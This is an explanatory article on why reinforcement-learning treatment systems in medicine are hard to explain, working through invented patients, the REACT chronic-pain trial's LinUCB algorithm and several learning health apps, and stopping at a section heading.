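# Explainability in reinforcement-learning therapy systems: opaque reward-driven decisions in clinical settings

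## How reinforcement learning chooses a treatment, and what it means to explain the choice

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that maximize a numerical score added up over time. It became famous through games such as Go, where the score depends on winning. In medicine, the actions are treatments and the score is some measure of how patients fare. Researchers have applied it to drug doses in intensive care, insulin for diabetes and text messages for people with depression. In *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of 246 articles, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) describe the difference from earlier medical AI as a move from the question "what will happen" to "what should be done".

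Explainability is, roughly, a therapy system's ability to show people why it made a recommendation. Clinicians have an interest in these explanations because they are responsible for the treatment. A treatment policy's recommendations are harder to explain than the output of a program that reads scans because of how the policy chooses them.

### One patient, two treatments

Dana, an invented patient, is in stepped care for depression, where patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help and move up if they do not improve. Each week a program recommends either a full session with a therapist or a short message with an exercise to try alone. Broadly similar programs exist. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 1,121 adults in which an algorithm chose the messages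 for one group.

The *state* is the information about Dana that the program receives when it chooses: her latest score on a depression questionnaire, how she slept, and whether she answered last week's message. Her tone of voice on the phone is part of the state only if somebody records it. The *action* is the session or the message. The *reward* is the number that the designers train the program to maximise, here the number of points by which her questionnaire score falls each week. This is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for getting well and staying well, which is presumably what Dana wants but takes longer to measure. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns her state into a recommended action.

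Picking the action with the best reward this week would be easy, and often foolish, because some treatments pay off late. Most reinforcement learning therefore works with *value*, the total future reward expected after taking an action in a given state. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, designers usually shrink the later ones by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1:

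G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the first week, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. The value of an action is the program's estimate of the average G that follows it.

Suppose a full session yields 2 points this week and 2 next week, while the message yields 1 point this week and 4 next week, once Dana has had time to practise the exercise. Neither has any effect after that.

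| Discount factor | Full session | Short message | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | message |
| 0.5 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 | tie |
| 0.3 | 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 | 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 | session |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | session |

The bottom row shows how a *contextual bandit* works, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks the best immediate reward and ignores later consequences. Dana and the predicted effects of both treatments are the same in every row, so part of the reason for her recommendation is a number that a designer set before she became a patient. An explanation that mentioned only her sleep and her questionnaire score would leave that part out.

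A therapist also weighs relief now against relief later without stating a discount factor, but Dana can argue with her therapist about that tradeoff. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the example of a patient with type 2 diabetes who wants tight glucose control before an important event and a more conservative approach at other times, so the right discount factor depends on what the patient prefers. It is also not obvious from the number how much weight later outcomes get. With a factor of 0.9 per week, which sounds far-sighted, a relapse a year away counts for about 0.4% as much as a relapse today.

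Real systems also discount later outcomes. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained dosing policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used a discount factor of 0.99 in training and a factor of 1, which means no discounting, in evaluation. Most reinforcement-learning work on sepsis divides the patient's stay into four-hour steps, a convention that goes back to an influential 2018 study. The step length also affects how quickly outcomes lose weight. At 0.99 per step, survival 80 hours away keeps about 82% of its weight with four-hour steps and about 45% with one-hour steps.

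The program also has to estimate the points, since nobody tells it that a message yields 1 and then 4. In Q-learning, a common method, it stores a value for each pair of state and action and corrects that value slightly after every observed case. Suppose the stored value of a message for patients like Dana is 3.0. A new patient gains 1 point in the first week and reaches a state whose best action is worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, this case gives an estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the designers set each correction to a tenth of the gap, the stored value rises from 3.0 to 3.16. After thousands of such corrections, the stored value may be quite accurate, but it doesn't show which patients changed it or why they improved. For problems with very many states, a neural network replaces the table of stored values, so there is no longer a separate entry to look up for each state and action.

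### No answer key

If a program detects eye disease in a photograph of the retina, an ophthalmologist can examine the patient to check whether it is right. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, accordingly ask that a clinical model's outputs hold up against an observed outcome or a "ground truth".

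Dana's recommendation can't be checked against a known correct answer. If she gets the message and her score falls by five points over two weeks, nobody sees what the session would have done. If she gets worse, the session might have been worse still. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a study of sepsis treatment, lists as an open problem that a treatment policy has no obvious measure comparable to a classifier's test accuracy. The researchers relied on medical expertise to interpret their results, and they stopped training after two passes through the data because they had observed that longer training gave results that made less clinical sense. That may well have been wise, but it makes the policy's agreement with clinical expectation weak evidence that the policy is good, since the researchers had used that expectation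 to select it.

The contrast with diagnosis is less sharp in psychiatry than in ophthalmology. Joyce and colleagues point out that psychiatric diagnoses relate to symptoms only probabilistically and map onto biology many-to-many, so the "truth" used to score a diagnostic model is often another clinician's judgement. A randomised trial can show which of two treatments works better on average for patients like Dana, but not which would have worked better for her. Where there is no trial, researchers turn to *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a treatment policy different from the one they received. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against describing a high estimate as clinical improvement, because the estimate holds only under its stated assumptions.

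There may also be several good treatments. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) proposes policies that return a set of nearly equivalent actions and let the clinician choose among them. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) notes that a policy may gather the right evidence, reason coherently and still select a different but defensible treatment. On 34 cases, it compared oncologists with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the result depended heavily on the scoring. The model did better on the choice of regimen (3.206 points out of 5, against 2.912), the oncologists did better on gathering information (3.000 against 2.647), and the oncologists had the higher overall reward (0.573 against 0.537). Giving the regimen more weight in that reward would have narrowed the oncologists' lead or reversed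 it.

Opacity is therefore a more serious problem in a treatment policy than in a diagnostic program. A hospital might reasonably use a diagnostic program that nobody understands if it has a long enough record of correct answers. A treatment policy's record is largely an estimate, so a clinician who wants to check a recommendation has to look at what went into it.

### Four things a clinician may be unable to see

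When the therapist sees the recommendation "short message", at least four things behind it may be hidden: the system's objective, the rule it uses to choose, the evidence behind that rule, and the role of chance or continued learning. It helps to distinguish them because a system can disclose any one and conceal the rest.

The objective consists of the reward and the settings, such as the discount factor, that determine how rewards add up. Small changes to the objective can have large effects. *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation* (2022) reports that a sepsis policy trained only on the final outcome recommended no treatment in 52.68% of states, while clinicians gave none in 27.78%. The policy withheld treatment less often when the researchers also rewarded intermediate progress. Zhao argues that if small changes to the reward produce qualitatively different policies, the researchers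 have found a problem with how the objective is specified, not the best policy. He wants studies to document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

He also objects to writing absolute prohibitions as large penalties, because other rewards can outweigh a penalty. In Dana's case, suppose the designers subtract 10 points whenever a patient deteriorates sharply within a week of receiving a message, and this happens after one message in fifty. The expected penalty is 0.2 points per message. At a discount factor of 0.9, the message leads by 0.8 points, so the program still recommends it. A therapist told that the system "penalises deterioration" would probably expect a stricter rule.

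Even if the therapist knew the objective, she would still not know the rule that takes the program from Dana's answers to "short message". Most writing on opaque AI is about this rule. Joyce and colleagues call a system a black box when the computation between input and output is too complex for anyone to explain the output, with deep neural networks as the standard example. In reinforcement learning the inputs can be obscure too. In Sun and Tang's system, a neural network compresses each patient's history, which includes 38 recorded features, into a shorter list of numbers, and the policies act on that list. None of those numbers has to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise.

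The estimate that a message yields 4 points in the second week could rest on four hundred patients like Dana or on four. Zhao notes that a policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least. Even a large number of records can mislead. If therapists sent messages mainly to patients they already judged to be recovering, those patients would have improved anyway, and the program would count their improvement as an effect of the message. Statisticians call this confounding, and more records of the same kind do not fix it. A therapist could not detect it by reading the full rule, because a rule learned from confounded records looks just like one learned from a good trial.

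Finally, the recommendation may depend partly on chance. A program that learns while it treats must sometimes *explore*, choosing an action partly to learn its effect and not because it predicts the best result. If it does so for one patient in ten, the therapist cannot tell from the screen whether Dana is the one. The policy may also have changed since last week, so that the same answers from the same patient now lead to a different treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning* avoids exploration by learning from past records without trying anything on patients, but chance still affects the training. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) retrained a sepsis system with different input features, network designs, time steps, rewards and random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start off the random steps in training),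 and found that such changes can significantly alter the learned policy. There are no clinical grounds for preferring one seed to another, as there can be for a reward or time step.

### Readable policies and added explanations

Engineers can make a policy understandable in two broad ways. They can build an *interpretable policy*, one simple enough for people to read and check directly. For Dana, it might be a short decision tree: if the questionnaire score is below 15 and she answered the last message, send another; otherwise book a session. Or they can leave the policy opaque and use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* after the decision, such as a line on the screen that reads "main factor: improved sleep". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by what they try to explain: the whole policy,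 a particular sequence of decisions, or a single action. A therapist in a session with Dana mostly wants an explanation of a single action, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system has more use for an explanation of the whole policy.

A readable tree is useful, but it shows only the rule for choosing a treatment, not why training produced that rule. Two trees trained with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 could assign Dana different treatments. The therapist could easily read both trees, but neither would show that the difference came from the discount factor.

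An added explanation may also be untrue. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about software that processes language, but its distinction between plausible and faithful explanations also applies here. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the decision. Improved sleep is a plausible reason for giving Dana a lighter treatment, and a therapist would accept it even if the program had ignored her sleep. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the program's actual reasoning.

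They also argue that people cannot detect the fault by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Even if users decide better with the explanation than without it, that does not prove that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. They give the example of a fictional system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the punctuation and their performance improves, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

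Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires testing the software itself. In Dana's case, one could change the sleep entry back to "poor", run the program again and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, there is reason to doubt the explanation. Such tests are limited because they assume that each input contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They also think readable models need testing, since "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be verified. This includes decision trees when a branch depends on something like an "engagement index" that a neural network has computed in a way the reader can't see. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of cases.

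### "Explainability" in psychiatry

Mental health researchers have not settled on any of these meanings. Joyce and colleagues searched for papers on explainable AI in psychiatry published between January 2018 and April 2022 and found 15 original studies and 10 reviews. Few of the original studies defined the term. By the reviewers' count, the researchers in 10 of the 15 relied on their technique to supply the meaning of "explainable", and that technique was most often one that ranks the inputs by importance. A later review of chatbots, *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, found that writers used "explicability" and "explainability" interchangeably. It counted 26 articles on explicability, transparency and trust, 10 of which only stressed that one of these was relevant.

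Joyce and colleagues propose to replace "explainability" with "understandability", which has two parts. A model is transparent if its inputs, and the features it derives from them, are close to how clinicians understand the same information. It is interpretable if it meets at least one of three conditions: people can state how it computes its output, its internal parameters have a clinical meaning, or its presentation lets a user explore how outputs change with inputs. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs to give a probability, meets all three. The last condition is lenient, because a neural network with sliders for adjusting its inputs would meet it even if a therapist could not read its policy.

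Their proposal also reflects the 15 studies behind it. Nearly all of them concerned prediction or finding patterns in data, and none is listed as using reinforcement learning. For a model that predicts a diagnosis, clear inputs and a clear computation would answer most of a clinician's questions. But Dana's program could fully meet the definition, and her therapist might still not know that the designers had set the discount factor at 0.9 or that this week's message was an experiment.

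## A pain programme that chose how much therapist time each patient got

Dana's choice between a full session and a short message has a real counterpart in pain care. Between July 2017 and April 2020, John Piette of the University of Michigan and his colleagues recruited 278 patients with chronic back pain from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system for a randomised trial called REACT. Both groups took a ten-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which for chronic pain teaches skills such as relaxation, pacing and questioning catastrophic thoughts about the pain. For one group, a reinforcement-learning system decided each week how much therapist time each patient got.

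A shortage of therapists prompted the programme. Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) report in the trial protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, that half of VA facilities had no psychological services for pain. They also doubted that every patient needed ten long sessions, since as many as a quarter of psychotherapy patients improve after one or two. Their system, called AI-CBT-CP in the published trial, was meant to find out which patients could manage with less.

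### The trial and its results

Every day an automated phone call asked patients in the AI group about their mood, sleep, pain and pedometer step count. Once a week the system used the answers to recommend a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message from the therapist commenting on the patient's reports. The comparison group was offered a 45-minute call every week. According to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022), the researchers assigned 1.4 patients to the AI group for every one in the comparison group, to give the system more people to learn from.

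REACT was a noninferiority trial, meaning it tested whether a cheaper treatment was worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. The main outcome was the score on the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24, where higher scores mean worse disability. The protocol set the margin at 2 points, the smallest change considered clinically significant. The figures below come from Healio and from the trial's abstract, as reprinted by Neuroscience News.

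| Outcome | AI group | Comparison group | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean disability score, 3 months | | | −0.72 (−2.06 to 0.62) |
| Mean disability score, 6 months | | | −1.24 (−2.48 to 0) |
| Meaningful improvement in disability, 6 months | 37% | 19% | 18 percentage points (about 4 to 32) |
| Meaningful improvement in pain intensity, 6 months | 29% | 17% | 12 percentage points (about 1 to 23) |
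| Completed all weekly sessions | 82% | 57% | 25 percentage points (about 14 to 36) |

The intervals marked "about" are rough estimates from the published P values (.01 and .03) and, for completion, from the group sizes.

At three months, the interval shows that the AI group might have been worse by at most 0.62 points, which is well inside the margin. At six months, the average difference favours the AI group, but it is smaller than 2 points and the interval touches zero. The abstract reports no significant differences in the secondary outcomes, including pain intensity, although more patients in the AI group passed the threshold for a meaningful improvement in pain intensity. The system used about 135 minutes of therapist time per patient, 30% of the 450 minutes that a full course of weekly 45-minute calls would take. The completion rates need careful interpretation, because listening to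 a recorded message is easier than keeping a 45-minute appointment.

These results are good, but they came from a package of daily calls, recorded feedback, shorter sessions and an algorithm. No group in REACT got the same three kinds of session on a fixed or random schedule, so the trial cannot show that the algorithm's choices helped anybody. In simulations run before the trial, the team assumed that any patient who responded to an automated session would also respond to a longer one. Under that assumption, the system could save therapist time but could not produce better results than the standard course. The simulations predicted 93% of the usual gain in physical activity for 44% of the therapist time. If the six-month advantage is real, either the assumption is wrong for some patients or something else helped, such as more patients staying in treatment.

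A later VA trial gives some support to the second possibility. RheumNow reports that researchers assigned 764 patients with chronic musculoskeletal pain either to a self-directed version of the therapy or to sessions with a clinician. According to MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain*, the self-directed patients reported daily to an automated system and received recorded feedback from a coach each week. This is close to giving everybody the REACT option that used the least therapist time. After four months, pain interfered less with the self-directed patients' lives than with the lives of patients who saw clinicians (5.26 against 6.23 on a 10-point scale). ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026) adds that the self-directed patients completed more of their expected sessions. The clinicians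 worked under usual practice conditions, with 4 to 11 sessions, so the comparison is not the same as REACT's. Still, the daily calls and recorded feedback may well have produced most of the benefit in REACT, and the weekly choice of session rather little.

### What changed after the protocol

The system used in the trial differed from the one in the protocol. The long session was 45 minutes instead of an hour, and the reward combined step count with how much pain interfered with the patient's life, instead of using step count alone. The protocol specified the LinUCB algorithm. Healio's account of the published paper mentions only a "multidimensional matrix" from which the system calculated a score for each of the three options, which is consistent with LinUCB but doesn't confirm that the trial used it.

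Such changes are normal between a protocol and a result, but anyone who used the protocol to explain a REACT recommendation would have the wrong reward and possibly the wrong algorithm. Healio quotes Piette's team conceding that they made some design decisions with incomplete information and that other choices might have given different results.

### A bonus for uncertainty

LinUCB is a contextual bandit, so only the coming week's reward counts. It dates from 2010, when researchers used it to pick news stories for visitors to a website. For each possible action *a*, here each type of session, it calculates a score:

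score(a) = θₐ·x + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The state, x, is a list of numbers that describe the patient this week. The weights θₐ reflect how much each number has counted towards a good result from session type *a* in past cases, so θₐ·x is the predicted benefit. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for uncertainty. It depends on Aₐ, a matrix that summarises the patients who have already had that type of session, and on α, a number that the designers set. The algorithm recommends the session with the highest score.

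When the week's reward, r, comes in, the algorithm updates the record of the session type that it chose and leaves the other two alone. It adds xxᵀ to Aₐ, adds rx to a running total bₐ, and recalculates the weights as θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ. (Aₐ starts as the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, so that the sum works before there are any data.)

In the simplest case, the algorithm has no data that distinguish one patient from another, so x is 1 and the bonus is α/√(n+1), where n is the number of times the algorithm has used that type of session. With α at 1, the bonus is 0.20 after 24 uses, 0.10 after 99 and 0.05 after 399. With real patient data, the bonus depends on how many similar patients have had that type of session, so bonuses are large for an unusual patient.

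Ray is an invented veteran with back pain. In this example, the algorithm has used long calls 399 times, short calls 24 times and recorded messages 99 times.

| Session | Predicted benefit | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45-minute call | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 15-minute call | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Recorded message | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Ray gets the 15-minute call, although the algorithm predicts that the long one would help him more. It picks the short call because its prediction for that call is the least certain. This is exploration, which may be a good reason for the sake of later patients but is not a therapeutic reason for Ray. If the prediction stayed at 0.50, the algorithm would recommend the short call 20 times in a row before the bonus shrank enough for it to recommend the long one. If the designers had set α at 0.5, Ray would have received the long call immediately, because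 it would have scored 0.625 against 0.60 for the short call.

This can be defended, because patients in a randomised trial have already agreed to let chance decide part of their treatment, and the algorithm can't learn whether the short call works just as well without trying it. The protocol also states openly that patients who enrol early are expected to get less personalised treatment than those who enrol late. But the recommendation can mislead, because a therapist who sees "15-minute call" next to Ray's name will naturally think that Ray is doing well enough to need less help.

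The protocol describes the system's choices as probabilistic, but standard LinUCB always makes the same choice given the same records and the same patient. Perhaps the team added a random element, or perhaps "probabilistic" refers loosely to estimates that shift as data arrive. The difference matters for an audit because an auditor can recalculate a bonus that decided Ray's treatment, but would need a record of the draw and the odds if the choice was random.

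LinUCB is fairly easy to interpret compared with a neural network, though. Its predictions are weighted sums, and the computer has every number in Ray's table when it makes its choice. Showing those numbers to the therapist would have taken very little effort.

### What the therapists received

Under the protocol, therapists got a list of recommendations each Monday morning, one for each patient, and had a final schedule for the week by noon. They also saw what patients had reported in the daily calls about steps, skills practice and pain-related functioning, so they had much of the information that went into the system. The protocol does not mention any predictions, bonuses or reasons accompanying the list.

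Therapists also had little freedom to depart from the recommendations. The researchers planned to check that every session in the AI group stayed within 15% of its assigned length, about two minutes either way for a short call, and to give therapists corrective feedback if they drifted. This was sensible for the trial, because therapists who gave everybody a long call would have erased the difference under study. But it also means we can't infer from the therapists' compliance whether they found the recommendations sound.

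A panel of experts in pain, therapy and trials could limit what the algorithm was allowed to choose. In the protocol's example, if a patient's activity falls by more than 20% two weeks in a row, the programme recommends two hour-long sessions, whatever the patient had the week before. A rule like this is absolute, unlike the penalties that Zhao criticised, and very easy to explain. But a therapist who reads only "hour-long session" cannot tell whether the rule or the algorithm produced it.

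She also cannot tell from the list whether missing data was the cause. When step counts were missing, the protocol had the system choose cautiously, which at the extreme meant an hour with a therapist every week. The protocol also called for treating implausible jumps in the step count as missing data. A long session could therefore mean that a patient was getting worse, had stopped answering the phone, or had typed an extra zero in his step count. Missing data was probably not often the cause in REACT, since the system had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions.

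Staff time is another hidden consideration. Piette and colleagues wanted the algorithm to improve functioning across the whole population while giving each patient the type of session that demanded the least staff time. Ray may not object, and somebody has to ration scarce therapists. But if he gets a recorded message, it matters to him whether the system expects it to help him most or to help about as much as the alternatives for less money.

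### More steps and more pain

The protocol calls the definition of the reward a crucial decision and gives reasons for choosing the step count. Steps are an objective measure of physical function. Getting patients to move more is a direct aim of the therapy, and national guidelines list activity as an outcome for such programmes. A pedometer reading is also harder to influence than a pain rating, although patients in REACT read the number off the device and entered it themselves. Pain-related functioning was part of the state, so the algorithm would use it in making choices but would not be rewarded for improving it. The researchers planned to examine afterwards whether a combined reward would have worked better, but they adopted one before or during the trial.

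Suppose that over three weeks Ray's step count improves by 0.4 on a common scale, while his pain's interference with his life worsens by 0.5. If the reward counts only steps, the algorithm records a gain of 0.4 and attributes it to the sessions he had. If steps and interference are weighted equally, it records a loss of 0.05. If steps get 70% of the weight, it records a gain of 0.13. The weighting therefore determines whether the algorithm learns to repeat Ray's treatment or avoid it, and Healio's account of the trial does not give the weighting.

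The expert panel's example rule would not catch Ray either, because it responds to a fall in activity and his activity is rising.

It isn't obvious which of these rewards is right. The therapy aims partly to overcome fear of movement, so a patient who walks more despite the pain may be doing exactly what his therapist hopes. He may also be overdoing it. Each week the programme set patients a walking goal 10% above their average for the week before, and a patient who met eight such goals exactly would more than double his steps. The course also taught pacing, so a therapist would want to ask Ray whether he is making progress or overdoing it. Most patients' steps and pain improve or worsen together, so it takes a patient like Ray to show what the system counts as progress. An explanation that said only "patient is progressing" would not tell the therapist that Ray's steps had improved while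 his pain had not.

One strength of REACT is that its main outcome was the disability questionnaire rather than the reward. The questionnaire measures something closer to what patients want than a step count does, and the system's average result on it was good. Some patients could still have walked more while their pain got worse.

### Whether the system learned

Two later analyses examined whether systems of this kind improve with experience. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) to improve chronic pain care* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) used 11,133 interactions with the 168 patients in REACT's AI group. That is about 66 per patient over 70 days, so most were presumably daily calls. The system made far fewer treatment decisions, at most 1,680 over ten weeks, which is not many for learning what suits which patient. The reward scores rose over time, and simulations suggested they would keep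 rising with more patients.

Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023) summarise those findings in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk While Conserving Counselor Time*, a paper about PowerED, a programme for people at risk from opioid painkillers. PowerED enrolled patients who had gone to an emergency department in pain and reported some misuse of opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, the LinUCB algorithm chose between a brief automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call from a counsellor. The analysis covers 2,439 weekly interactions with 228 patients.

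The reward was a risk score from 1 (best) to 7, which the system calculated from three questions about the past day: whether patients had taken more of their medicine than prescribed to relieve pain, taken somebody else's, or taken it for other problems such as poor sleep. The three questions counted equally. A patient who answered "once or twice" to the first and "not at all" to the rest scored 2, and so did a patient whose only misuse was taking a friend's pills once or twice, though a counsellor might see the two cases quite differently. Patients who reported taking no opioid pills all week scored 1.

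The system selected live calls 33.5% of the time in the first five weeks of the study (95% interval 27.4% to 39.7%) and 16.4% of the time after 125 weeks (12.7% to 20%). Risk scores fell over the same period. Among patients with the highest risk at the start, the estimated score fell from 2.3 to 1.3 over 120 weeks, while the other patients showed no significant improvement.

Piette and colleagues conclude that the new mix of sessions led to the better scores. That is plausible, but the analysis only compares later patients with earlier ones within the PowerED group. It leaves out the study's randomised enhanced usual care group, and if scores fell there too, something other than learning was responsible. For instance, recruitment moved from the emergency department to the telephone during the pandemic, which may have brought in different people. The researchers did adjust for how far each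 patient had got in the programme. The REACT protocol planned a stronger test, comparing the AI and standard groups separately among early and late recruits, but the trial's abstract does not report it.

The drop in live calls may also partly reflect how the system broke ties, rather than any discovery about what works for whom. In 81% of the weeks with reports, patients already had the best possible score, so there was often little to choose between the three sessions. When a live call and an automated one tied, the system picked the automated one to save counsellors' time. Patients also completed only 59% of their assigned live calls. If the algorithm judged live calls by what happened after it chose them, it may have scored them lower because patients didn't complete them, rather than because counselling didn't help.

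This kind of evidence, like the trial result, concerns averages, and in both programmes the policy behind those averages kept changing as patients enrolled. A good average, which some people would accept in place of an explanation, doesn't show why one patient got an automated call in a particular week. The algorithm may have predicted that the call would help most, given it a large bonus because it had rarely tried that option on such patients, or found the options tied and chosen the call to save the counsellor's time. It may also have used old answers, since PowerED had a current report in only 73% of patient-weeks and otherwise used the most recent one. To find out, an auditor would need the three predictions and three bonuses from that week, and the weights from the day of the decision.

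## Phone apps that keep learning while patients use them

The REACT system made one decision a week about each patient and sent it to a therapist. Health apps on phones often make several decisions a day, and no clinician sees them before they take effect. Most of these decisions are small, such as whether to send an encouraging message now, and a toothbrushing reminder doesn't need a formal explanation. But the same difficulties would arise with any program that learns during use, and the researchers behind three of these apps have published a good deal about how to check such programs.

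HeartSteps encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk more. Oralytics prompts dental patients to brush properly, and MiWaves aims to help people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the HeartSteps algorithm, and *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes the other two.

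| | HeartSteps | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5 a day | 2 a day for 70 days | 2 a day for 30 days |
| State | Recent messages received, app use, location, how variable the user's steps have been at that time of day | Time of day, brushing and prompts over the past week, whether the user opened the app yesterday | Time of day, recent app use, recent cannabis use |
| Action | Send a walking suggestion or not | Send a prompt or not | Send a message or not |
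| Reward | Steps in the next 30 minutes (on a logarithmic scale) | Seconds of good brushing, minus a charge for too many prompts | Engagement with the app and its suggestions, from 0 to 3 |
| Update | Every night, separately for each user | Every Sunday, one rule for everybody | Every day, with a shared part and an individual part |

HeartSteps also records the temperature and the user's recent step counts, but it uses them only to predict how much the user will walk without a suggestion, not to estimate how much walking a suggestion would add. A plausible explanation such as "no suggestion today because it is cold" would therefore be false.

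The MiWaves algorithm is meant to reduce cannabis use, but its reward is based on a proxy, how much people use the app, on the assumption that engaged users will smoke less (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The algorithm would therefore receive the maximum reward for a participant who completed every task but smoked as much as before.

The MiWaves pilot ran from March to May 2024 with 122 people. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 112 of them afterwards. Participants completed 77% of their check-ins, and 73% of those surveyed reported no messages at inconvenient times. These figures suggest that people found the app acceptable, but because everybody in the pilot got it, they don't show whether it reduced cannabis use. One participant complained that "sometimes messages seemed random". The choice of message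 was random, because the algorithm decided only whether to send one and the software then drew it from a pool.

### A rule that changes overnight

HeartSteps gave each user a new decision rule every night, so the rule behind an earlier decision no longer existed unless someone had saved a copy. The algorithm made choices on 83 of the 90 days the researchers analysed for each user, which means up to about 7,500 versions of the rule across 91 users. Oralytics had far fewer because everyone in the trial shared one rule for a week at a time.

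People can check a fixed policy before any patient uses it by testing whether its training has converged and asking clinicians to review its choices. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, point out that researchers can validate a policy that learns during a trial only after the trial has ended, when participants have already received all their prompts. Auditors also can't infer much from a good first-month result about a version of the policy that did not exist until the third month.

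Pooled learning also makes decisions harder to explain. Lena, an invented Oralytics participant, has brushed badly for two weeks and never opens the app. On Saturday evening the algorithm gives her a 55% chance of a prompt, and on Sunday evening, with exactly the same state, 65%. The chance rose because Sunday morning's update took in a week of data from everyone in the trial. A full explanation would have to refer to other people's brushing, and the trial could hardly show her their records.

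The Oralytics team pooled the data because 140 decisions per person are not many to learn from. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested that choice after the trial by simulating the trial 500 times with a pooled rule and 500 times with a separate rule for each person. Average brushing was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. Among the poorer brushers, at the 25th percentile, the two did not clearly differ (43.05 against 43.02 seconds). They conclude that pooling was worth it. But the average gain of 0.3 seconds is small, and separate rules would have made it possible to explain Lena's prompts using only her own data and the algorithm's starting assumptions.

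HeartSteps learned from each user separately, but it set those starting assumptions using data from an earlier pilot study. MiWaves used an algorithm, introduced in *reBandit* (2024), that estimates both how people respond in general and how each participant's response differs.

### What to record

To reconstruct one of these decisions, an auditor needs a record made at the time. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues warn that some of the data cannot be recovered later, for instance if an operating-system update forces a code change during a trial. Here is what a usable record of Lena's Monday evening might contain.

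| Record | Invented entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| State, as the algorithm received it | Evening, 28 seconds of brushing on average, few recent prompts, app not opened | What the algorithm knew about her |
| Version of the policy and the code | Ninth Sunday update, code version 1.3 | Which rule applied |
| Data behind that update | All participants' records up to that Sunday | Where the rule came from |
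| Probability of each action | Prompt 0.65, no prompt 0.35 | Which action the algorithm favoured, and how strongly |
| Random draw | 0.71, so no prompt | Whether chance decided |
| Fallback | None | Whether the policy made the choice at all |
| Action and reward | No prompt, 35 seconds of brushing | What later updates learned from |

The algorithm set a 0.65 probability of sending Lena a prompt, but the random draw came out above 0.65, so she got none. Without a record of the draw or the random seed that generated it, an auditor could not tell this outcome from a software fault.

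The record also needs to keep the data as the algorithm received it. In HeartSteps, sensor data sometimes arrived too late for the nightly update, so the system filled in estimates. The trial's database was updated when the real data arrived. That is good practice for most research, but anyone who later reads the corrected database will see different data from what the algorithm used for that update.

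Every morning, Oralytics prepares a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and the phone downloads it when the user opens the app. The schedule uses current information for the first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it assumes that the user's brushing has not changed and that she has not opened the app. After that, it decides each prompt at random with even odds. Lena hasn't been opening the app, so tonight's prompt may come from a ten-day-old schedule, made with a policy that the system has since replaced. The log therefore has to record which schedule was on her phone.

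### Why the apps choose at random

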